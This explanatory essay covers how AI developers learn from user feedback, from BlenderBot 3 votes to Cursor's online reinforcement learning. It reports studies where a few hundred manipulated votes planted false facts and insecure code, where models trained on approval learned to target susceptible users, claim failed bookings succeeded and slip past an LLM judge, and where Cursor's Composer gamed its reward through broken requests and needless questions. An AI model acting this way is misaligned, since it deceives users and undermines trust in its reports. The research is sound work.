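The reviewers of GPT-6.2 Astra had different incentives. A reviewer with a large audience gains attention by publishing early and taking a strong position, and a harsh verdict may attract more readers than a mild one. Their reviews show that early access does not guarantee politeness, but neither these reviewers nor Anthropic's customers are a random sample of opinion.

Companies can reduce the pressure on testers by asking for the three tasks on which a model did worst, rather than for an overall rating. A tester who wants to stay on good terms with the company may hesitate to call the model bad, but will find it easier to send those tasks. They are also more useful to engineers than a rating.

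### Why ask experts at all

Experts can catch confident errors that most users miss, if they take the time to check. A lawyer at Harvey, for example, is likely to notice when an answer about a contract overlooks an important clause. But one lawyer there called the model's output "smart and analytical" after a single query, a comment more about its manner than its accuracy.

People who have used many models for the same work can also compare a new model with earlier ones and explain what is wrong with it, which is more than a thumbs-down shows. In April 2025, OpenAI's own experienced testers sensed a fault that had not shown up in the ratings, but the company overruled them.

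Benchmarks can miss a fault even when they measure accurately. OpenAI emphasised Astra's low cost per task, a figure that includes computing but not the time of the person supervising it. Suppose a job costs $4 in computing with a new model and $12 with the old one, and rescuing a stalled job takes an engineer half an hour, or $50 in wages. The $8 saving disappears if the new model stalls on 16 more jobs in every 100 than the old one, though its computing cost is still a third as much. An engineer who has to rescue those jobs will notice the difference within days.

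A few such experts, whose tasks are unusually long and difficult, cannot tell how many users the fault affects. But once they describe it, the company knows what to count in an A/B test.

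## Small groups that distort feedback

A few expert testers can reveal a fault that ratings miss, but a few users can also make a model worse. Some vote carelessly or to cause trouble, and a determined user may vote to spread a false claim. Others sincerely approve of replies that are bad for them.

### Who voted on BlenderBot 3

Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT appeared. Meta built this research demonstration partly to collect feedback, and any adult in the United States who accepted the terms could use it. The model is long obsolete, but Meta published many of the conversations and votes, and paid crowdworkers to check a sample of them.

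*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot whose users could give any reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, users saw a menu of possible reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or another reason. The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed about 227,000 conversations from a chatbot's first three and a half months. About 31% of users gave feedback, but only about 4% of the chatbot's replies received any. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down were about equally common, although crowdworkers judged 83% of all replies good. Differences in how likely users were to rate a reply could explain this gap.

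The crowdworkers often disagreed with the users. They approved of 90% of the replies that users had liked, but also of 82.5% of those that had received no vote, so a thumbs-up added little information. A thumbs-down added more, but crowdworkers still approved of 38% of the replies that users had marked as off topic and 53% of those marked as nonsensical. When all the reasons are weighted by how often users gave them, crowdworkers approved of nearly half of the disliked replies. Those complaints may still be valid, because a user may know better than a stranger whether a reply answered the question.

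Many users were abusive, and Xu and colleagues classed about a quarter of conversations as adversarial because a safety filter flagged more than 5% of the messages. Most of the feedback in these conversations still seems to have been sincere. Crowdworkers approved of 36% of the replies that users had marked as off topic in adversarial conversations, compared with 39% in ordinary ones. The chatbot's replies were also inappropriate about four times as often in adversarial conversations, so a company that discarded every rude user's votes would lose many reports of its chatbot's worst failures.

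The mix of users also changed with publicity. Before the launch, Meta had attracted a few users with a small advertising campaign. They were much less hostile than people who arrived after the press coverage, and they talked less about divisive politics or Meta itself. A quiet preview may therefore reveal little about how people will treat a chatbot once it is in the news.

### Judging the voter as well as the vote

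Shuster and colleagues noticed that people who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send more. This suggests judging a vote partly by the voter's other votes. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, using simulated users divided into "helpers" and "trolls".

In their test, a program learned to distinguish safe messages from unsafe ones. The training data came from about twenty simulated users, who each labelled about ten messages. In most runs, half the users were trolls. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time, and lazy trolls labelled mostly at random. "Gaslight" trolls submitted only messages that were hard to recognise as unsafe, and marked them all as safe.

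Most of the methods began by hiding part of the data, training on the rest and predicting the hidden labels. Per-example removal deleted every label that disagreed with the prediction. Per-user removal counted each user's disagreements and deleted all the labels of anyone with too many. A combined method deleted the worst users and then the doubtful labels of everyone else. Ju and colleagues also tried a blended score for each label:

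score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the probability the program gave the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other labels, and α sets the balance between them. The method deleted labels with low scores.

A single disagreement between the program and a user is weak evidence that the user is a troll, so it helps to look at the user's record. Suppose the program disagrees with 70% of a troll's labels and, because it makes mistakes of its own, with 20% of a helper's. One disagreement raises the odds that the user is a troll by a factor of 3.5. Seven disagreements in ten labels raise them by a factor of about 340, if the program's mistakes are independent.

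The table shows the program's error rate on clean data after each kind of filtering.

| Method | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | Lazy trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Per-example removal | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Combined method | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Blended score | 4% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Removal with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

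Deleting whole users worked less well than deleting single labels. An ordinary troll is right a fifth of the time, so deleting one also discards correct labels. With about twenty users, wrongly deleting one helper removes 5% of the data. The combined method did best against ordinary trolls.

All four filters made the program worse when used against gaslight trolls. The program had no correctly labelled examples of such difficult messages, so it could hardly recognise the false labels. Per-example removal found only 12% of the false labels, and 71% of the labels it deleted were correct. Per-user removal found 63% and deleted no correct labels, yet the program's error rate was highest with this filter, which is hard to explain.

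Ju and colleagues also tried the blended score on 81 real BlenderBot 3 conversations, where it identified poor or offensive messages better than a method based on each message alone. But this tested whether the score could find people who wrote bad messages, and the votes that Xu and colleagues examined suggest that these are often not the people who cast unreliable votes.

### What the votes added to BlenderBot 3x

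In 2023 Meta used the data to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Xu and colleagues first compared several reward models by how often they matched crowdworkers' judgments of whether a reply was good. One trained on users' votes matched them 80.7% of the time. Removing users whose votes looked unreliable raised this to 82.0%. The gain was much smaller than in the simulations, probably because far fewer than half of the real users were trolls.

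A reward model trained on crowdworkers' judgements scored 88.8%, and adding the filtered users' votes raised this only to 89.2%, although there were about four times as many votes as judgements. The comparison favours the crowdworkers, since they also supplied the correct answers for the test. Users' votes were still useful where Meta had nothing better. In trials with a small version of the chatbot, a reward model trained only on votes raised the share of replies scored as good from 83.3% to 89.5%, and one that also used crowdworkers' judgements and safety data raised it to 90.4%. When replies were instead scored by their similarity to answers from Meta's own experts, the votes alone brought only about a quarter of the gain.

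For the full version, the reward model labelled replies from the public conversations as good or bad, including replies nobody had voted on. Training then made the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. After three rounds, crowdworkers approved of 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. This test covered 213 conversations and left out those with unsafe messages. On the public website, the share of replies with a thumbs-up rose from 2.1% to 3.5%. The share with a thumbs-down fell from 1.6% to 1.4%, which could be chance. As with OpenAI's first API customers, users probably contributed most through what they wrote to the model, while hired people did most of the judging.

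### When one person votes with a purpose

Someone who votes with an aim can do more damage than careless voters, who mostly add noise. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that if a developer trains a model on users' votes, someone who can only write prompts and vote on the replies may be able to change what the model tells everybody. In the experiments, a few hundred manipulated votes made a model more likely to accept false statements about an invented animal, repeat false financial news and write insecure code. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only such tests would not have noticed.

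The effect depended heavily on the conditions. Hillel and colleagues used small open models with about 7 billion parameters and simulated the feedback. When the model chose between two given statements, the share of false choices about the invented animal rose from 5% to as much as 65%. When the model answered in its own words, the false facts appeared only after the researchers used far more manipulated feedback. Even when they manipulated half of a much larger feedback set, the false facts appeared in only 16% of answers.

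Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of the model's own solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it believe something new. They also tried a second training method and describe its effects as comparable, but they report 11% on the two-statement questions, far below 65%.

Adding more ordinary feedback gave less protection than one might expect, because most of it concerned other subjects and did not contradict the manipulated votes. So a company can't assume that millions of honest votes will outweigh a few hundred dishonest ones. Limiting how many votes count from one person should help, although one person may have several accounts. In an invitation-only preview, each tester's votes make up a larger share of the total, but the company knows who the testers are and can trace a suspicious pattern.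 Hillel and colleagues did not test commercial systems, and some companies may already have effective safeguards.

### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

A small group can also distort feedback without meaning to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on the approval of simulated users. A language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers created four settings in which a bad reply could earn a good rating:

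- In conversations resembling therapy, users described a harmful habit, such as gambling, and some wanted the chatbot to endorse it.
- In a booking service, the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the error and gave low ratings when the chatbot mentioned it.
- Users asked whether to try something risky. If they did, they enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.
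- Users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions, and liked replies that agreed with them.

The researchers began with Llama 3 8B, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the current version held new conversations, and the researchers trained it on the highest-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging harmful habits, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the risks of what users were considering, and agreeing with extreme political views. Several of Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

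At first, every user in these experiments rewarded bad replies. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of these susceptible users to as little as 2%. The model still learned to encourage harmful habits in them, while giving nearly everyone else suitable advice. It could tell the two groups apart because each conversation began with notes that described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

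The model could single out susceptible users by a trait unrelated to gullibility. In another version, where half of the users were susceptible, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage harmful habits in people who liked red. When the opening information was identical for all users, the model had to rely on what they said during the conversation and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

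How the researchers chose training examples may help explain why 2% was enough. They used only the top 6.25% of conversations as positive examples. If they selected from all users' conversations together, and the susceptible users gave the highest ratings, those users could have supplied almost a third of the positive examples. Thumbs-up buttons may have a similar effect, since very enthusiastic users are probably more likely to press them.

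Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply. It can learn what pleases annotators in general, but not which ones are easily flattered. A chatbot that remembers its users has much more information about each of them.

### Remedies that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training data into every round. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But it improved the model's results on standard safety tests, which made a harmful model look safer.

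Those tests had already missed much of the problem. Models trained on the approval of susceptible users often scored about the same as before on tests of sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting were susceptible, the scores did not differ from the original model's. The test questions contained nothing to suggest a susceptible user, so they didn't prompt the model to behave differently.

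The researchers also used an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking service, the judge stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to talk people out of booking in ways the judge often failed to filter out, such as asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

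In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the harmful replies, but the model still became harmful because it learned from borderline replies that the judge let through. If encouraging replies keep earning the highest ratings, training still favours the most encouraging replies left after the worst are removed.

### How far the simulations can be trusted

The 2% figure does not measure how many real users are susceptible, or show that a company's model would find them. Williams and colleagues wrote instructions that made some users reward bad replies, described those users in notes the model could read, and collected a rating for every reply. Real chatbots have less complete information about their users and get ratings on a much smaller share of replies. Real booking tools do not always fail, and people who try something risky don't always enjoy it. The researchers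 acknowledge that parts of their settings are unrealistic and say they aimed to show that such behaviour can arise, not how common it is.

Their conversations also lasted only one or two turns. The researchers tried longer ones, but training became unstable, so the experiment shows little about how a model might influence someone over weeks.

Still, the central assumption is plausible. Cheng and colleagues found that real people preferred advice that supported their side of a dispute, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that training on approval can make a deployed chatbot flatter its users. Neither shows that a model will single out vulnerable people. Testing this directly would mean repeatedly training a model on vulnerable people's reactions and letting them talk to each new version, which would be hard to justify ethically. A company could more safely check its existing logs to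 see whether its model gives different advice to people with similar problems but different profiles.

### How an average rating can hide harm

An update that harms a minority can raise the average rating because the minority is small. Suppose 1,000 people give a model an average rating of 7.0 out of 10. An update slightly improves its tone, and 980 of them raise their average rating from 7.0 to 7.1. The other 20 also averaged 7.0 before the update, but the new version encourages them in a harmful habit.

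If those 20 people dislike the change and lower their average rating to 4, the overall average still rises, from 7.00 to 7.04. The company could find this harm by comparing groups of users, if it had recorded what sets the 20 apart. But if they enjoy the encouragement and give the new version an average of 9, the overall average rises to 7.14. Comparing groups would then make the new version look even better, because the people being harmed would appear the most satisfied.

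Somebody other than the user has to judge the conversations to find the second kind of harm. If the model encourages the habit in 2% of the conversations about it, then by the 3/n rule a random sample of 150 such conversations has a 95% chance of including a harmful one. If only one conversation in a hundred is about the habit, a random sample of all conversations would need about 15,000 for the same chance. The judge also has to recognise the harm, which the automatic judge in the booking experiment often failed to do.

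## Experiments on learning from what users write back

Only about 4% of BlenderBot 3's replies received a vote, but people who don't vote often react in their next message. They rephrase the question, point out a mistake or ask for something that was missing. Companies already store these messages, which contain more detail than a thumbs-down. Researchers disagree about whether training on them produces a better model.

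### Finding complaints in old conversations

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such reactions in two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The latter came from the voting site now called Arena. They sorted users' follow-up messages into praise, no feedback, and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, saying the answer was wrong, saying so and correcting it, and asking for missing information.

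Under this broad definition, feedback is very common. The researchers labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards, though praise was rare.

GPT-4o-mini did the labelling so that there would be enough examples for training. It made many mistakes. On the hand-labelled conversations, 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36% of all the messages that contained feedback. When it also had to tell complaints from praise, only 30% of the messages it labelled as complaints were complaints. Many of the "complaints" in the later experiments were therefore probably something else.

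Training on praise turned out to be risky. In the LMSYS conversations, the requests that led to praise were vaguer than average, and many came from people who were trying to get the model to break its rules and encouraged it when it complied.

### When the request caused the complaint

Liu and colleagues gave their detector an example in which a user explains that by "house" they meant apartments. The first answer may have been a good response to the question as written.

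In the LMSYS conversations, requests that led to complaints scored 0.23 on a measure of clarity and substance, compared with 0.31 for random requests. WildChat showed no such difference, so vague requests may matter most on a site where many people type something just to test the models. Refusals explain few of the complaints, since they made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

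Another of their tests suggests that users' complaints often add requirements that weren't in the original request. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers using the complaint, and a reward model scored the old and new versions. For WildChat, the rewritten answer scored higher 84% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, but only 46% of the time when it was given just the original request.

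### A gain on short questions and a loss on long ones

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. For most versions, they trained on new answers written by GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model. It answered random requests, answered requests that had led to a complaint, or revised the original answer to address the complaint. One other version used only the original answers and trained the model to make those that earned praise more likely and those that led to complaints less likely.

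GPT-4 graded the results on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written for the test, while WildBench uses real requests that are about five times as long. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat.

| Training examples | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, sorted by praise and complaint | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
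| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Revisions that used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on the revisions gave the best MT-Bench scores, but on WildBench it did worse than training on new answers to random requests, and Vicuna fell below its starting score. With the LMSYS conversations, the revisions helped Vicuna on MT-Bench but not Mistral, and they again did worse on WildBench than new answers to random requests. Mistral's large gains came mostly from imitating a stronger model, since it improved most on WildBench when the training ignored complaints.

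Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes follows clear instructions less closely. The detector's mistakes could also explain the result. If it mistakes an ordinary next question for a complaint, the "revision" answers a question the user had not yet asked, and the model learns to answer unasked questions.

### Repairs that the judges overlooked

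In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the feedback is useful and the grading is at fault. They first took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 hard questions, mostly about code, maths and logic, and had another model plant four kinds of error in them. This produced 2,000 faulty answers with known corrections. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts deleted every account. A simulated user then explained the correction in a short, casual message.

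Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, revised each faulty answer once with the message and once without it. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 real complaints from public conversations. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the fault. In a separate comparison, it chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint.

| Faults and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose revision without feedback | Judge chose revision with feedback |
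|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini | 86% | 96% | 37.8% | 27.2% |
| Planted, Qwen | 49% | 81% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| Real complaints, Gemini | 70% | 89% | 55.4% | 32.5% |
| Real complaints, Qwen | 26% | 53% | 51.8% | 35.0% |

Feedback raised the repair rate every time. Even when the feedback was only that the answer was wrong, Qwen's repair rate on planted errors rose from 49% to 60%. But in three of the four comparisons, the judge more often chose the revision made without feedback.

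Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked only at cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the fault and the revision without it had not. For planted errors, the judge chose the repaired answer 55% of the time with Gemini's revisions and 81% with Qwen's. For real complaints, the figures were 34% and 54%. The judge could recognise the planted errors, choosing the original answer about 97% to 99% of the time over a faulty copy that was otherwise almost identical. But it missed errors when the two answers also differed in other ways, and revisions made without feedback contained more style changes.

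These mistakes are common enough to change the result for real complaints. If the judge had chosen the repaired answer in all 215 such cases among Gemini's revisions, the revisions made with feedback would have led by 47% to 42%. On planted errors, Gemini's revisions with feedback would still have trailed slightly, by 32% to 34%. Some of the judge's other choices may have been sound, because when both revisions fix the fault, the one made without feedback may be better in other respects.

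The evidence from real complaints is weaker. Nobody knew the right answer, so a revision counted as "fixed" if it did what the user's message asked, which gives an advantage to a model that has read the message. When people checked these verdicts, agreement was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had also discarded about half of the real complaints because acting on them would not help other users. They would leave out, for example, a complaint from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then wanted it to be vegan.

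### Where the studies disagree, and how to settle it

Both groups found that automatic graders often favour answers that ignore the complaint. Liu and colleagues conclude that complaints are a noisy source of training data, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the graders. Both could be partly right, since they studied different complaints. A clear correction of a real error can be useful for training even if the average follow-up message is not.

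Don-Yehiya and colleagues also did not train any models. They expect their findings to hold in training, but their experiment does not directly explain the poor WildBench scores. The models in that test answered new requests, which contained no complaints, so the judge could not have overlooked that a response addressed one.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did train models on follow-up messages, and needed neither a detector nor a judge to do so. For each word of the original answer, they compared the probability that the model gave it before and after reading the user's next message:

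signal = log(probability after reading the message / probability before)

Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", the model adds an explanation, and the user objects. If the probability of the word that starts the explanation falls from 0.6 to 0.06, the signal is the natural logarithm of 0.06/0.6, or about −2.3, and training makes that word less likely.

Researchers trained four small models on users' unfiltered follow-ups in 14,000 WildChat conversations. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit, all four improved, but only by 0.2 to 1.3 points. Gains on AlpacaEval, which an LLM grades, ranged from 0.9 to 8.2 points. One model got slightly worse at hard maths and coding prompts. Training on the follow-ups therefore did little damage and may have helped a little, though gains of about a point could be chance.

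In a decisive experiment, researchers would train three copies of one model on the same requests. The first would learn from new answers that ignore the user's complaint, the second from revisions that use it, and the third from revisions that use a complaint from another conversation. Researchers would then test all three on new requests and judge the answers without a language model, by running programs, checking facts, or having the person who made each request pick the best answer without knowing which copy wrote it. Comparing the second and third copies would show whether the content of the complaint matters or whether any extra round of revision helps.

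If the second copy makes the fewest errors but LLM judges still rate it below the first, Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right about training too. If it makes no fewer errors and neither the judges nor the people who made the requests prefer it, Liu and colleagues are right. Repeating the test without the complaints that help only one user would show how much the result depends on which complaints are included.

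### When users write nothing

Many users neither complain nor press a button, and their silence is not a negative rating. ImplicitRM, the method that Wang and colleagues developed for learning from signals such as copying, divides cases into four groups according to whether the user liked the answer and whether they were inclined to act. Users copy an answer only if both are true. The other three groups look identical in the logs:

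- The user liked the answer but was not inclined to act.
- The user was inclined to act but disliked the answer.
- The user disliked the answer and was not inclined to act.

The method estimates two chances from the text of the prompt and answer: q, that the user likes the answer, and t, that the user is inclined to act. The chance that a user liked an answer they did not copy is then

q(1 − t)/(1 − qt)

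Let q be 0.6. If a user doesn't copy the answer to a factual question where t is 0.9, the formula gives a 13% chance that the answer is good, so the lack of copying is fairly strong evidence of a bad answer. For small talk where t is 0.1, the chance is 57%, barely below the original 60%. Training counts the small talk as 57% of a good example and 43% of a bad one, then updates both estimates and repeats.

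Wang and colleagues prove that this is unbiased, meaning the average training penalty is the same as if every user's opinion were known. They assume that the estimated chances of belonging to each group are correct and that liking an answer doesn't affect the inclination to act. They also treat every copy as a sign of approval, although people sometimes copy a bad answer to show a friend.

The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy. A company can see from the logs how often people copy a type of answer, which is q multiplied by t, but it can't see q or t separately. If people copy 30% of answers, they may like all of them and copy only some, or they may like 30% and copy every one they like. To find out which, the company has to ask some silent users, as it does with thumbs-up clicks.

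The test of ImplicitRM was also easier than real use. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, whether users liked an answer was the only thing that affected their chance of copying it, so they were as likely to copy small talk they liked as a fact they liked. The method's large gains therefore show that it can allow for liked answers that nobody copied, but not that it can handle copying rates that vary by topic.

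Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid online workers as they read answers, and used webcams to estimate where they looked. With these signals, a reward model's accuracy rose from 55% to 64%. Few users would let a chatbot record them through a webcam, but many websites already record mouse movements.

### Training a coding assistant on live behaviour

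Users' behaviour is easier to interpret when they have a job to finish. Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models, one of which, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trained it on which suggestions people accepted. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

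0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only when the chance that the programmer will accept it is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, which carries out whole coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, and Daily Dose of DS dates the cycle to March 2026. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, retrains the model and tests it for new faults. It can release a new version every five hours. The training data therefore come from almost the same model that Cursor is training, whereas Meta's monthly preference data became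 outdated between versions.

In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error. Faster responses may explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction.

Meta had kept users' reactions out of its characters' reinforcement learning because a model could exploit them, and Composer did exploit Cursor's rewards:

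- Composer reads files and runs commands by sending requests to other software. Cursor had been discarding training examples with invalid requests. Composer learned to send a broken request when it was likely to fail a task, because it then avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken requests as failures.
- Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it was not penalised for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

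The second exploit resembles behavior Cursor had wanted from Tab, which also avoids a penalty by doing nothing. A programmer loses little when Tab makes no suggestion, but someone who has given Composer a task expects it to do the work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are hard to pull off with real users, because people who need working code are unforgiving. That is plausible for broken requests and endless questions, but users are less likely to object to flattery, and they may keep code for months before anyone finds a security hole in it.

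### What "too long" can mean

Cursor could fix its rewards because its engineers had worked out what Composer was doing. User complaints need the same kind of investigation. Suppose someone asks why their tomatoes are splitting, receives 600 words and replies "too long". Recording that reply as a low score discards even the little information it contains. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, point out that a correct but repetitive answer and a concise one full of typos could both receive a score of 0.8.

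In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) propose comparing each complaint with the original request. If every good answer would have the property the user wants, the model should learn it as a default. If only some good answers would have it, a second component learns when to apply it. Replies that don't reliably show how to improve the answer, such as an unrelated request for a poem, are not used for training.

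Under this rule, the same two words can call for very different changes:

- If the user had asked for at most 100 words, the model broke an instruction. The company can train it to obey such limits, with a program that counts words as the reward signal.
- The answer may make the same point three times. Training pairs can then contrast it with a version that has the same content and no repetition. If the reward model favours long answers, the company has to correct that too, or later training will bring the repetition back.
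- The answer may explain splitting and then move on to pests, soil and recipes. Removing repetition would not help here. The model needs examples that answer the question and stop.
- The request may have been unclear. Perhaps the user wanted one thing to do today, while the model explained how to plan next year's crop. Examples could start with the most likely answer and offer more, or ask what the user needs.
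- This user may simply prefer short answers, while other gardeners want the detail. The company should leave the default alone and offer a setting, or let the model remember the preference.
- The user may have been tired of waiting for the text to appear. A faster system would help, and the company may not need to change the answer at all.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave "Make it shorter" as an example of a subjective complaint to discard, while Li and colleagues treated a length limit as a requirement in their illustration. Either approach can be right, depending on what the user had asked for.

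The company can find out which cause is most common by offering three shorter versions to a few hundred people who complain. One removes only repetition, another removes side topics, and the third gives just the main answer. People's choices would show which kind of shortening they wanted, which their original complaints did not.

Skipping this step and penalising length everywhere can leave more readers dissatisfied. Suppose 5 readers in 100 find the tomato answer too long. A shorter default answer satisfies 4 of them but leaves out a step that 6 of the other 95 needed. Complaints about length fall from 5 to 1, while the number of dissatisfied readers rises from 5 to 7. The 6 new ones will say the advice didn't work, if they write back at all, so a team that counts only complaints about length will think the change succeeded.
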